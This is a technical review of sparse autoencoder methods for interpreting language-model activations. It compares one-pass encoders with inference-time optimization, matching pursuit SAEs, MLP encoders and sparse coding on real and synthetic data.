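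Running times can differ more than the operation counts suggest, because the greedy methods must finish each step before starting the next. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* describes engineering steps that make OMP practical at scale by exploiting the fact that most entries of every atom in its dictionaries are zero. For an ordinary dictionary, using the compute of roughly 20 to 100 SAE passes per token is feasible for studying a few thousand prompts, but it is a serious obstacle to searching a large corpus for the texts that activate each latent.

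### Replacing the encoders of L1-trained SAEs

In a 2024 update, Google DeepMind tested ITO on SAEs trained with different L1 penalties on the activations of a one-layer language model. Gradient pursuit generally recovered significantly more of the model's loss than the SAEs' encoders did at the same L0. The update reports similar results at other sites and in larger models.

The comparison at equal L0 somewhat favours ITO, because barely active latents inflate the L0 of standard SAEs. Gradient pursuit rarely selects such latents, and its smallest non-zero activations are usually much larger. Part of the gain could therefore come from removing these weak activations rather than from choosing the important latents better.

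ITO also lets researchers test each dictionary at many L0s. As in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' tests, the best dictionary came from a much less sparse SAE, even at low L0s. Here, that SAE had an L0 of 99. Smith checked this without gradient pursuit by keeping only the encoder's largest activations. With 20 active latents, a dictionary trained at an L0 of about 100 still recovered more of the loss than an SAE trained at an L0 of 20.

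These results differ from those of the toy model in *Sparse but Wrong*, where an SAE trained at too low an L0 reconstructed better at that L0 than the correct features did. The toy SAEs had no L1 penalty. In the DeepMind experiment, SAEs with a lower L0 also had a stronger penalty, which may have harmed the atoms enough to outweigh any advantage of training at the L0 used in the test.

There is little evidence on interpretability. Smith inspected a few latents by hand and found no obvious difference between the activations that ITO and the encoder produced. For one interpretable latent, from an SAE with an L0 of about 40, the two sets of values agreed closely when the feature was strongly present, but the low values were barely correlated. ITO also typically chose different latents from the encoder, especially among the weaker ones.

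The disagreement on weak values could mean that ITO finds features that interference hides from the encoder, as in the three-atom example, or that the weak values are mostly noise. Smith leaves both possibilities open. The update therefore recommends ITO for comparing dictionaries but advises against routinely replacing the encoder with it without a more detailed study of interpretability.

### Tests on newer SAEs

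JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have less shrinkage for ITO to correct. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested this on Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAEs of different sizes, all from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and with an L0 near 60. For each token, they had gradient pursuit use the same number of active latents as the encoder.

ITO reduced the SAEs' unexplained fraction of variance by 3% to 5%. The paper doesn't specify whether these are relative reductions or percentage points, but they are probably relative, because it uses "absolute" elsewhere for percentage points. If so, an SAE that left 20% of the variance unexplained would leave 19% to 19.4% with ITO.

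Engels and colleagues also examined which part of the error ITO removed. They fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error from the original activation. The part the map predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. For example, if an SAE returned 0.9x for every activation x, its error would be 0.1x and entirely linear. ITO left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, and they suggest that it mainly fixes easy linear errors such as shrinkage.

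Shrinkage is a doubtful explanation for the errors that ITO removed in these SAEs, because their L0 penalty doesn't push the latents' values down. The paper reports that Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, but an SAE with no shrinkage would also produce reconstructions of that length if it left 19% of the squared length unexplained. The errors could also come from interference between active latents, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

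The very narrow band labelled "encoder error" in the paper's breakdown of SAE error covers only the reduction in nonlinear error, so it leaves out most of the improvement from ITO. Even the full 3% to 5% improvement is a lower bound on the encoder's shortfall, because gradient pursuit doesn't always find the best code.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* found larger gains. Its dictionaries have 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, and each atom has 7, 50 or 200 non-zero entries. With the decoder frozen and the same number of active latents, OMP reduced the relative reconstruction error by 15% to 25% compared with the trained encoder. OMP had lower error in every configuration tested, so the gain didn't depend on the atoms having very few non-zero entries.

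The same experiment included two algorithms that can drop atoms they chose earlier. Normalized iterative hard thresholding (NIHT) takes gradient steps and keeps only the k largest latents after each one. CoSaMP adds several atoms at a time, refits them and then prunes the set back to k. OMP coped better with real activations than either, even though it cannot drop an atom once chosen. The paper attributes this to the activations not being exactly sparse in the learned dictionary, which seems to disturb OMP's one-at-a-time selection less.

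The gap between the 3% to 5% on Gemma Scope and the 15% to 25% here could come from differences in the algorithms, error measures, language models or dictionaries, which nobody has varied one at a time. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' earlier comparison suggests that the encoder's training method matters too, since gated SAEs gained much less from ITO than standard ones did.

### Dictionaries from other sources

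Per-sample inference can be run on any dictionary, including one no SAE has learned. Google DeepMind tried gradient pursuit with as many random atoms as the SAE's decoder has, and it performed very poorly. A good algorithm therefore can't reconstruct these activations well from arbitrary directions, and ITO's success with SAE dictionaries depends on the directions learned in training.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds its dictionary from the language model's activations. It runs matching pursuit on each new activation and adds the activation as an atom if the existing atoms reconstruct it badly. With about a million tokens, ITDA matches the performance of SAEs trained on hundreds of millions. Building a dictionary for GPT-2 takes minutes instead of hours, and ITDA has also produced dictionaries for models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

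On Pythia models, replacing the activations with ITDA's reconstructions raised the language model's loss by about as much as SAE reconstructions did, or slightly more. On Gemma 2, ITDA's reconstructions raised the loss substantially more than the SAEs' did, even though ITDA solves for each code separately and the SAEs use a single pass. In experiments with known features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues likewise found that running FISTA on an SAE's dictionary barely improved the recovery of those features.

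## Training the dictionary with an iterative or deeper encoder

Replacing the encoder of a finished SAE doesn't change its atoms, but the encoder used during training affects which atoms the SAE learns. On each input, the reconstruction loss moves an atom in proportion to its latent's value, so it doesn't update the atom when the encoder wrongly leaves that latent at zero. Several groups have therefore trained SAEs with stronger encoders, mostly targeting the features that one-pass encoders handle worst. These are features whose directions overlap strongly and features nested inside one another, as "poodle" is nested inside "dog".

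### Feature absorption

Nested features lead to absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive where a more specific one is active. *A is for Absorption* (2024), by David Chanin and colleagues, gives the example of a latent that seems to detect words starting with S. It activates on most of them but not on "short", which has its own latent. The atom for "short" includes part of the "starts with S" direction, so the reconstruction still contains that information. Chanin and colleagues show that absorption happens even when every feature is linear and sparse, as long as the features form a hierarchy.

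A small case shows why. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", with p and c perpendicular. The second feature never occurs without the first. Compare a dictionary with the atoms p and c to one with the atoms p and q = (p + c)/√2:

| Input | Code with atoms p and c | Code with atoms p and q |
|---|---|---|
| p (another word starting with S) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| p + c ("short") | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

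Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs perfectly. On "short", the second dictionary needs one active latent instead of two, and its activations sum to 1.41 instead of 2, so L0 and L1 penalties both favour it. The forum post *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* derives the same result for a pair of features, showing that absorption leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the pressure towards absorption comes from the sparsity term.

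A one-pass encoder can compute the absorbing code exactly. The row p − c detects the general feature and subtracts the specific one, giving 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. The row √2·c gives 0 and 1.41. Apart from shrinkage, this code is optimal for the dictionary, so the amortization gap is zero and per-sample inference would return the same code. A method that learned its dictionary with per-sample inference and the same penalty would favor the same atoms.

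Restricting the encoder can prevent absorption in simple cases. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* studies four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, using an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. According to a follow-up, *Broken Latents*, tying the encoder's rows to the atoms prevents absorption in this setting. In the example above, with tied rows p and q, the input p + c gives latent values of 1 and 1.41, which reconstruct it as 2p + c. The absorbing dictionary therefore has a large error, so training favours the correct one. But when the same researchers trained tied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, they still found problematic patterns in the latents.

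### The case against the shared encoder

*The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* nevertheless attributes absorption, feature splitting, dead latents and dense latents (those active on a large share of inputs) to amortized inference. Researchers interpret activations one at a time and need a good explanation of each, but a shared encoder is trained to minimize the average loss over all inputs, and the weights that give the best average may encode some inputs badly.

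Sun and colleagues tracked these faults during training. They found trade-offs between them, and more sparsity usually made several of them worse. They then reduced the SAE's reliance on its encoder in two ways. A semi-amortized version starts from the encoder's code and improves it for each input, while a non-amortized version solves for each code from scratch. The faults became much less severe. They take this as confirmation that amortized inference was responsible.

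This doesn't follow for absorption. If we refine the absorbing dictionary's code for "short", (0, 1.41), under an L1 penalty, the second latent falls to 1.41 − λ and leaves a residual of λq. The first latent, which is the general one, activates only if the residual's inner product with p exceeds λ. That inner product is 0.71λ, so the latent stays off. However, refinement can activate a latent that interference had hidden, as in the three-atom example, and a test for absorption may count such a latent as absorbed. This could explain some of the improvement even if the encoder doesn't cause absorption.

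An unofficial summary of the paper on the site Paper Notes describes the refinement as a few ISTA steps on the SAE's own decoder. It reports that, for a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, refinement cut the normalized squared error from 1.499 to 0.087 and the absorption rate from 0.225 to 0.134. If these second-hand figures are right, the SAE was broken before refinement, because an SAE that always returned zeros would have a normalized error of about 1. The improvement is therefore little evidence about amortization in a working SAE.

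A more informative comparison in the same summary uses a BatchTopK SAE. Increasing the refinement steps from 5 to 50 reduced the error from 0.477 to 0.046, but absorption rose from 0.110 to 0.121. Solving the sparse-coding problem far more accurately didn't reduce absorption further, as one would expect if the optimal code for the dictionary is itself absorbing.

Refining every code takes a lot of compute, so Sun and colleagues propose a compromise, the Local Amortized SAE (LocA-SAE). It groups latents by angular variance, a measure of how widely the inputs that activate a latent differ in direction. Angular variance is 1 minus the length of the average of these inputs, after each is scaled to length 1. It is 0 when the inputs all point the same way and rises as their directions spread out. A high value suggests that the latent responds to unrelated things.

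According to the Paper Notes summary, LocA-SAE sorts the latents into eight groups that share one decoder. Each group has its own encoder matrix and its own limit on active latents. Training starts from an ordinary SAE and fine-tunes it with these limits. On Pythia, the absorption rate was 0.055, lower than with refinement, but the squared error was higher, at 0.427.

If the group encoders are linear, as the summary implies, dividing the encoder into groups doesn't make it more powerful. Each latent in an ordinary encoder already has its own row, and sorting the rows into eight matrices leaves the pre-activations unchanged. LocA-SAE adds separate sparsity limits for the groups and additional training. Its results may therefore come more from how it divides the sparsity budget than from less amortization.

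### Matching pursuit as the encoder

*From Flat to Hierarchical* and a companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), introduce the matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), which changes the encoder more radically. Its encoder runs matching pursuit on the current dictionary for a fixed number of steps, and training minimizes the squared length of the final residual.

An MP-SAE unrolls matching pursuit, which means it turns the algorithm into a network with one layer per step. Every layer uses the same dictionary, and there is no separate encoder matrix, so an MP-SAE has about half as many parameters as a standard SAE with the same number of latents. The choice of atom at each step has no useful gradient, because a small change in the dictionary almost never changes which atom has the largest inner product. But the inner product and the residual left after each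 step both depend smoothly on the atoms. Training can therefore pass gradients back through all the steps while treating the choice of atoms as fixed, much as in a TopK SAE.

The residual allows the encoder to work with atoms that point in similar directions. Suppose atoms a and b have an inner product of 0.8, a third atom c is perpendicular to both, and the activation is

x = 1·a + 0.5·c

The inner products with the three atoms are 1, 0.8 and 0.5. A TopK encoder with k = 2 and rows equal to the atoms selects a and b, and misses c. Matching pursuit selects a and subtracts it, which leaves 0.5·c. The inner product with b is now zero, so the second step correctly selects c. An MP-SAE can therefore keep two atoms as similar as a and b in its dictionary, whereas in a TopK SAE with tied weights they would worsen reconstruction, because the encoder would often select b instead of another atom that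 the input contains.

The values can still be wrong when both similar atoms are present, because the value matching pursuit gives the first atom it selects includes part of the other's strength.

Like plain matching pursuit, an MP-SAE can select the same atom more than once. Costa and colleagues and *SynthSAEBench* both add up an atom's values across selections, so the number of steps is an upper limit on L0, the number of active latents.

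### Tests on a small hierarchy

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests MP-SAE on an artificial tree of 20 features. Eleven are parents, and three parents have three children each. A child can be active only with its parent, and never with another child, so each input contains one or two features. The paper's central idea is conditional orthogonality, which means that atoms at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, while atoms at the same level may overlap. This suits matching pursuit because subtracting a parent leaves the child's contribution intact. The experiment varies the overlap between siblings and compares MP-SAE with ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

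With no overlap, MP-SAE recovered the dictionary and the codes exactly. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs usually activated the right latents, but the children's atoms had absorbed part of their parents' directions. Parent latents were therefore too small whenever a child was active. If a child's atom points along c + 0.5·p, the input p + c gives the parent's latent a value of 0.5 instead of 1. This looks like shrinkage, but rescaling the parent's latent can't correct it, because it is accurate when the parent appears alone.

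Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided absorption, but they made siblings point partly away from each other, and some runs failed. MP-SAE still recovered everything at a sibling overlap of 0.3, but at 0.6 it recovered the overlaps only partly. At 0.9 every method did badly, and MP-SAE kept the levels of the hierarchy separate but did not preserve the similarity between siblings.

The experiment shows that MP-SAE can learn a hierarchy that other SAEs distort, but three features of its design make it hard to credit the iterative encoder:

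- The 20 features occupy 20 dimensions. As long as the feature directions are linearly independent, a single linear map can recover every code exactly, so the theorem about one-pass encoders doesn't apply. The standard SAEs had encoders capable of the right answer and training didn't find it.
- The other SAEs trained toward an average L0 of 1.36, the true value. MP-SAE had no such target. It continued until the residual was shorter than 0.05 or the set of active latents stopped changing, so it faced less pressure to save a latent by absorbing one feature into another.
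- MP-SAE was the only one with tied weights, which prevent absorption in a simple toy model even with a one-pass encoder.

Including a one-pass SAE with tied weights in the comparison would have separated the effect of tying the weights from the effect of computing a residual.

### Tests on images and vision models

Costa and colleagues trained MP-SAE and four one-pass SAEs (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK) directly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE reconstructed the images best at every L0 they tried. With ten active latents, it kept improving as they enlarged the dictionary, while the others levelled off.

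The ReLU SAE learned atoms that resembled whole digits, the other one-pass SAEs mostly learned pen strokes, and MP-SAE learned both. In its first steps, MP-SAE tended to select an atom resembling a clean digit, with a large value, and then add strokes to correct the details. For one image of a zero, the first two atoms gave the overall shape and an extra stroke inside it. This is a plausible coarse-to-fine hierarchy, although greedy selection encourages this order in any dictionary because it first picks the atom that explains the most of the image. The SAEs were also trained on pixels, so the experiment can't show whether MP-SAE finds features that a neural network uses.

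*From Flat to Hierarchical* compares MP-SAE with ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on last-layer activations from four image models: SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT. Each SAE had 25 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions. At the same sparsity, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the other three SAEs on all four models. The comparison does not include JumpReLU, which appears only in the MNIST experiment.

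The paper also measures how much the atoms overlap, using the Babel function. For a group size r, this takes the atom with the largest total overlap with any r others:

μ₁(r) = max over atoms j and groups S of r others of Σ |dᵢ · dⱼ|, summed over i in S

In the three-atom dictionary, every pair has an overlap of 0.5, so μ₁(1) is 0.5 and μ₁(2) is 1. MP-SAE's dictionaries had higher μ₁ values than the one-pass SAEs' dictionaries, but the atoms it used together on one input had lower values. The same pattern appeared on a small language model trained on children's stories. Part of this follows from the algorithm, because subtracting one atom lowers the scores of similar atoms. The pattern shows that MP-SAE uses a different kind of dictionary, but not that its atoms correspond better to the model's features.

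The most striking result comes from models that map images and captions into a shared space, such as CLIP. Standard SAEs tend to learn separate latents for the two, even when an image and a caption have the same meaning. *From Flat to Hierarchical* trained SAEs with five active latents on about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions, and gave each latent a modality score:

average value on images / (average value on images + average value on captions)

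A latent's score ranges from 0 if it responds only to captions to 1 if it responds only to images. Most latents in the standard SAEs scored near 0 or 1. MP-SAE's scores were much more evenly spread, with many near 0.5. The paper suggests that the first steps explain what is specific to images or to text, leaving the shared meaning in the remainder.

However, a score of 0.5 is weak evidence for a shared concept, because the score compares only average values. A latent active on pictures of zebras would score 0.5 whether it was also active on captions about zebras or on captions about trains. Supporting the claim also requires checking that individual latents have the same meaning in pictures and captions.

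Like matching pursuit, MP-SAE also has a practical advantage over TopK, because one can add steps after training without raising the error. On the language model, this was useful only for checkpoints from late in training. With earlier checkpoints, the error stopped falling after a certain number of latents.

### Encoders with learned layers

LISTA, Gregor and LeCun's learned version of ISTA, unrolls a different algorithm and makes the correction between latents trainable. With a step size of 1 and no penalty, one step of ISTA is

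new f = ReLU(Dᵀx + Sf), where S = I − DᵀD

Starting from f = 0, the first step is an ordinary encoder whose rows equal the atoms. The matrix S then corrects each latent for its overlap with the others. In the three-atom example, the off-diagonal entries of S are 0.5. The first layer gives (0.8, 0, 0). In the second layer, latent 2 receives −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3, so the missing feature appears in the code, which is now (0.8, 0.3, 0). The third layer gives (0.95, 0.3, 0).

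LISTA replaces Dᵀ, S and the thresholds with weights learned from data and uses a small, fixed number of layers. It can reach a good code in fewer steps than ISTA because its weights need to work only on inputs like the training data. *From Flat to Hierarchical* cites theoretical work on the fast convergence of such networks and other work suggesting that unrolling can also speed up dictionary learning. LISTA is hard to use for a large SAE because S is as large as the N × N matrix that made precomputed FISTA impractical for the GPT-2 SAE. Keeping S in factored form avoids storing the full matrix but requires another pass through the dictionary for each layer.

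A multilayer perceptron (MLP) encoder can also let latents depend on one another, without copying any particular algorithm. It passes the activation through one or more hidden layers before computing the code. O'Neill and colleagues trained such encoders on synthetic data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. When neither the codes nor the dictionary was known in advance, an SAE with an MLP encoder learned a dictionary whose MCC was roughly 10% higher than a standard SAE's, but its codes were only slightly better. Across other numbers of features and dimensions, the two encoders' codes were about equally accurate, with the MLP slightly ahead when there were more dimensions.

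### A deeper encoder on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then compared three methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. All three learned 16,896 atoms from 406 million tokens of web text, with an L1 penalty. The first was a standard ReLU SAE. The second had an MLP encoder with one hidden layer of 8,448 units. The third used the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), a per-sample method that took 100 gradient steps to find the codes for each batch.

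They scored 500 latents from each method. For each latent, they gave GPT-4o the ten tokens that activated it most strongly and the output words that its atom made more or less likely, and GPT-4o wrote an explanation. A second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which of at least ten new examples would activate the latent. The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted activations that were correct with the share of real activations that were predicted. Perfect predictions score 1.

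| Method | Normalized squared error | Mean L0 | Latents that never activate | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA | 0.070 | about 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder did better than the SAE on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, although it had twice as many dead latents. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an encoder needn't be simple for its latents to be interpretable.

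LCA doesn't fit the explanation that better inference produces better features. It is the only one of the three methods that solves for each code separately, yet it had the highest error and scored no better than the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues say they hadn't optimized LCA for a problem of this size, and think poor training is the likely reason. None of LCA's code values were exactly zero, so its L0 of 18.6 counts only values above 0.00001. The low score is therefore little evidence against per-sample inference in general, but the experiment also provides no evidence for it on a real language model.

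O'Neill and colleagues add that the MLP's lead over the SAE is still unexplained. One possible reason is size, since the MLP encoder has about 149 million weights and the SAE's has 13 million. Another is the choice of examples, since the explanations of the latents rest on each one's strongest activations. A latent that responds cleanly at the top of its range could score well and still be unreliable at low values, where most of the problems in earlier sections occur. O'Neill and colleagues recommend sampling the whole range in future work. They also leave JumpReLU and TopK SAEs for later comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show that an MLP encoder would beat the one-pass encoders researchers now use.

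The paper also reports a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 1,856 for the difference between the three methods, which is too high for three groups of 500 scores. The statistic can't exceed the number of scores minus one, or 1,499, so either the test used more data than the paper describes or the number is wrong. The difference between medians of 0.83 and 0.6 is large enough that the test matters little, but someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

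### Can an encoder be too powerful?

Bricken and colleagues worried that a strong encoder might find features the language model itself can't use. A high interpretability score doesn't rule this out. An MLP encoder can combine information in an activation to produce a latent for, say, French text about law. That latent might be easy to explain even if the encoder combined the language and the topic itself and the model never did so at that layer.

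O'Neill and colleagues note that the decoder is still linear, so one can still steer the language model with its atoms. One could therefore test a latent's explanation by changing the activation along the latent's atom and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Their interpretability score includes each atom's direct effect on the output words, which is a step towards this test, but they didn't run the model with the changed activations.

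There is more direct evidence that an encoder can also use its extra power to fit noise. *SynthSAEBench* also trained MP-SAEs on its synthetic data, and they reconstructed the activations well without learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to superposition noise, the small overlaps between features that share a space. They add that on language models, MP-SAEs also reconstruct activations well but score poorly on SAEBench. They think this may be why the simple linear encoder is so hard to beat despite its known limits.

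The benchmark's design produces a lot of this noise. Its SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as the data has features, to mimic SAEs for language models, which probably also have far fewer latents than the model has features. Even a perfect SAE of this size would leave a remainder from the features it has no atoms for.

A greedy encoder can easily reduce this remainder by selecting features that aren't present. As a rough calculation, suppose the remainder points in a random direction in 768 dimensions, unrelated to any of the 4,096 atoms. The best-matching atom would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with it by chance. Selecting that atom removes about 1.7% of the remaining squared error, and ten such selections remove about an eighth. Training then moves the selected atoms toward the remainders they helped to fit, which can pull them away from the true features. A one-pass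 encoder can't select atoms to fit the remainder because it never computes the remainder.

This may also explain why MP-SAE succeeded on the tree of 20 features. There, the dictionary had room for every feature, so once the encoder had found the right ones, nothing was left to fit.

Supporters of MP-SAE could answer that it suits only some kinds of data. *From Flat to Hierarchical* states that its aim wasn't to propose a superior SAE, and that the method may do badly when features don't form a hierarchy. SynthSAEBench does contain hierarchies, covering 10,880 of its features, and the directions at different levels are nearly perpendicular, as the method assumes. But the benchmark lacks siblings with strongly overlapping directions, so it doesn't test the case where MP-SAE should have the greatest advantage.

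The other answer concerns when to stop. SynthSAEBench always runs the full number of steps, while the experiment on the tree stopped once the residual was small. Stopping early might prevent an MP-SAE from fitting the remainder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left out early stopping because it complicates training and nobody had shown that it improves results. It would also require knowing how large the remainder should be, which is easy for synthetic data and very hard for a language model.

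The later study *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes MP-SAEs among 35 SAEs trained on the same synthetic data. It adds an SAE with perfect features and several deliberately damaged SAEs, including one with its atoms shuffled. These controls are especially useful for expressive encoders because they show whether a metric scores SAEs on true features or only on good reconstruction.

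### Fragmented concepts in images

Work on vision models suggests that some faults remain even with an iterative encoder, because they come from treating each activation separately. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes an activation for each one. Mencattini and colleagues describe SAE latents that detect an object in some of its patches and miss it in others, or that divide one region between several latents. They blame the training loss for assuming that patches can be treated separately. The loss sums a separate term for each patch, so shuffling the patches together with their codes leaves it unchanged. It therefore doesn't favour an explanation that covers a whole object, such as a staircase, over one made of scattered pieces. They point out that MP-SAE shares this assumption, since it solves for each patch's code independently of neighbouring patches.

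Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, changes both the encoder and the loss. For each patch, the encoder first estimates a smooth code using only the surrounding patches. It subtracts this code's reconstruction from the patch's activation, and a second encoder produces a local code for the remainder. Like MP-SAE, the method encodes a residual, but its first step uses information that isn't available to an encoder limited to a single activation. The loss encourages smooth codes to agree between neighbouring patches and local codes to differ.

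Mencattini and colleagues compared Spatial-SAEs with standard SAEs on synthetic images with known features, using 300 settings for each activation function. The table shows how often the Spatial-SAE did better.

| Activation function | Recovery of true features (MCC) | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% |

With three of the four, features improved but reconstruction got worse. SynthSAEBench found the reverse for MP-SAE, with better reconstruction but worse features. JumpReLU improved on both features and reconstruction, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

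Results on DINOv2, whose true features are unknown, support the same conclusion. For each labelled object class, the researchers found the latent that detected it best and divided its F1 score by that of a linear probe trained on the labels. With TopK, the average ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. The lost reconstruction accuracy was mostly in fine detail that varies from patch to patch.

Mencattini and colleagues also trained the same two-part encoder on the synthetic data with and without the spatial terms in the loss. Adding the terms improved the detection of true features in every setting, by up to 6.9 percentage points of F1. This part of the gain came from the loss, since the encoder's architecture was the same in both versions.

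## Whether the encoder or the dictionary causes the missed features

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so when an SAE misses one, nobody can check whether the dictionary lacked the right atom or the encoder failed to use it. Researchers therefore also test SAEs on planted data. They choose the feature directions and the strength of each feature on each input, then generate the activations from these. They can then replace the SAE's dictionary with the true one, or its encoder with a better method, and measure how much of the error disappears.

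The two main studies of this kind seem to conflict. O'Neill and colleagues find a substantial amortization gap, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues call the failure "a dictionary learning challenge, not an amortisation problem".

### Measures that separate the two faults

Both studies use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *SynthSAEBench* computes it from the atoms' directions, but these studies compute it from the codes, by correlating each latent's values with each feature's true strengths over many inputs. The MCC is then the average absolute correlation of the best one-to-one matches. A low MCC can come from either fault, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues add measures that look at the atoms and at the active latents separately:

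| Measure | What it compares | Fault it detects | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC of the codes | Latent values and true strengths | Any error in the codes | A latent's overall scale |
| Cosine similarity of the atoms | Atoms and true directions | Dictionary error | Everything the encoder does |
| Support precision | Share of active latents whose feature is present | False activations | Wrong values |
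| Support recall | Share of present features whose latent is active | Missed features | Wrong values |

In the three-atom example, the encoder returns (0.8, 0, 0) when the true code is (1, 0.4, 0). The dictionary's atoms have a cosine similarity of 1 with the true atoms, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, which correctly indicates that the encoder is missing features.

Precision and recall are less informative when the dictionary's atoms are wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the atoms to match latents to features, so wrong atoms make the matching arbitrary and lower both scores regardless of the encoder.

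Neither version of the MCC detects when latents are paired with the wrong atoms. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes a control SAE with shuffled atoms, in which each latent adds the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Both versions of the MCC stay the same because shuffling changes neither the latent values nor the set of directions. Support precision falls because it depends on which atom is paired with each latent.

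### Three settings with 16 features

O'Neill and colleagues planted 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active on each input. Compressed sensing suggests recovery is possible at this size, since 3 × ln(16/3) is about 5, which is less than 8. They compared encoders in three settings, which differ in what information the method is given in advance.

When the true codes are known, the encoder trains to maximize the cosine similarity between its output and those codes. This setting has no dictionary, so any shortfall comes from the encoder. An MLP encoder with 1,024 hidden units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the standard one-pass encoder. The gap was slightly wider in a larger run with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. MLPs of every width overtook the one-pass encoder after about the same amount of computation.

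In the **known dictionary** setting, the atoms are fixed at their true values, and the encoder learns to reconstruct the activations with them. Of the three settings, this one comes closest to measuring the strict amortization gap. MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the one-pass encoder, and inference-time optimization (ITO) scored highest.

When neither the codes nor the dictionary is known, each method learns both from 1,024 training examples. Sparse coding, which solves for each code during training too, scored over 10% higher on the codes than the other methods. Its dictionary was also about 10% better than the SAE's. But ITO on the SAE's learned dictionary scored about the same as the SAE's encoder.

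ITO therefore helped most with the correct dictionary and hardly at all with one the SAE had learned. Barin-Pacela and colleagues later found nearly the same thing. O'Neill and colleagues' larger run covers only the setting with known codes, so it doesn't show whether this difference holds at larger scale.

ITO's lead with the true dictionary may be partly due to its objective. As written in the paper, the encoders' objective in this setting is only the reconstruction error, while ITO's also includes an L1 penalty. Without a penalty, training doesn't favor the sparse code over the many others that fit. This doesn't affect the comparison between the MLP and the one-pass encoder, because both use the same objective.

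### Negative strengths and ReLU encoders

The planted strengths follow a standard normal distribution, so half of them are negative, but a ReLU encoder can't output negative values. Each input has three active features, and all three are positive on only one input in eight. No ReLU encoder can return the true code for the other inputs.

If the second feature in the three-atom dictionary has a strength of −0.4, the activation is −0.4·d2. The atoms sum to zero, so this equals 0.4·d1 + 0.4·d3, and the best non-negative code is (0.4, 0, 0.4). This code activates the two absent features and omits the one that is present. A method that allows negative entries can return (0, −0.4, 0).

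This also limits the MCC. A latent that matched every positive strength exactly and returned zero for every negative one would have a correlation with the true feature of only 0.73 in the small experiment and 0.71 in the larger one. ITO's highest score with the true dictionary was about 0.75, so much of the gap to a perfect score may come from the signs of the strengths.

The MLPs end in the same nonlinearity as the one-pass encoder, so they have the same restriction on signs. The signs therefore can't directly explain the MLPs' lead of about 0.1, though they may make the task harder in a way that suits a deeper encoder. ITO, by contrast, solves a problem that, as written, doesn't restrict signs. If the implementation also allowed negative entries, some of ITO's advantage over the encoder came from them. Sparse coding may not have had this advantage. O'Neill and colleagues mention "exponentiated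 codes" when they discuss a variant of it, which suggests that their implementation kept every entry positive.

The evidence for an encoder fault thus rests mainly on the MLP comparisons, and the exact size of ITO's lead is uncertain.

### Replacing the encoder and the dictionary in turn

Barin-Pacela and colleagues avoid the sign problem by drawing each active strength uniformly between 0 and 1. They plant between 50 and 10,000 features, usually with 10 active at once. The number of dimensions follows the compressed-sensing formula with a constant of 2, which gives 47 dimensions for 100 features and about 125 for 5,000. In the main comparison, every method trains on 5,000 examples:

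| Dictionary | Inference | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the SAE | SAE's encoder | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned with FISTA | FISTA | about 0.75–0.95 |
| True | FISTA | at least 0.95 |

In the second row, starting FISTA from the SAE's code instead of zeros gave the same result after 100 iterations, as expected for a convex problem. In the third row, training alternates between solving for the codes with FISTA and updating the atoms. With the true dictionary, FISTA worked well at every size, so the activations contained enough information to recover the features.

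Giving the SAEs more dimensions than the formula requires didn't close the gap. In tests with 50 to 200 features, their MCC levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, while FISTA with the true dictionary became nearly perfect. More training data didn't close the gap either. With 100 features, dictionary learning with FISTA improved from an MCC of about 0.5 on 100 examples to about 0.98 on 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed near 0.35–0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU SAEs fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

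The atoms had the correct lengths but the wrong directions. With 100 features, the dictionary learned with FISTA had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true one, while most SAEs levelled off before reaching that level.

TopK did much better than the other SAEs at this size. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, and about 90% of them were close to a true direction. Its dictionary gave an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations of features. About half of its active latents were correct, compared with a tenth for ReLU and JumpReLU.

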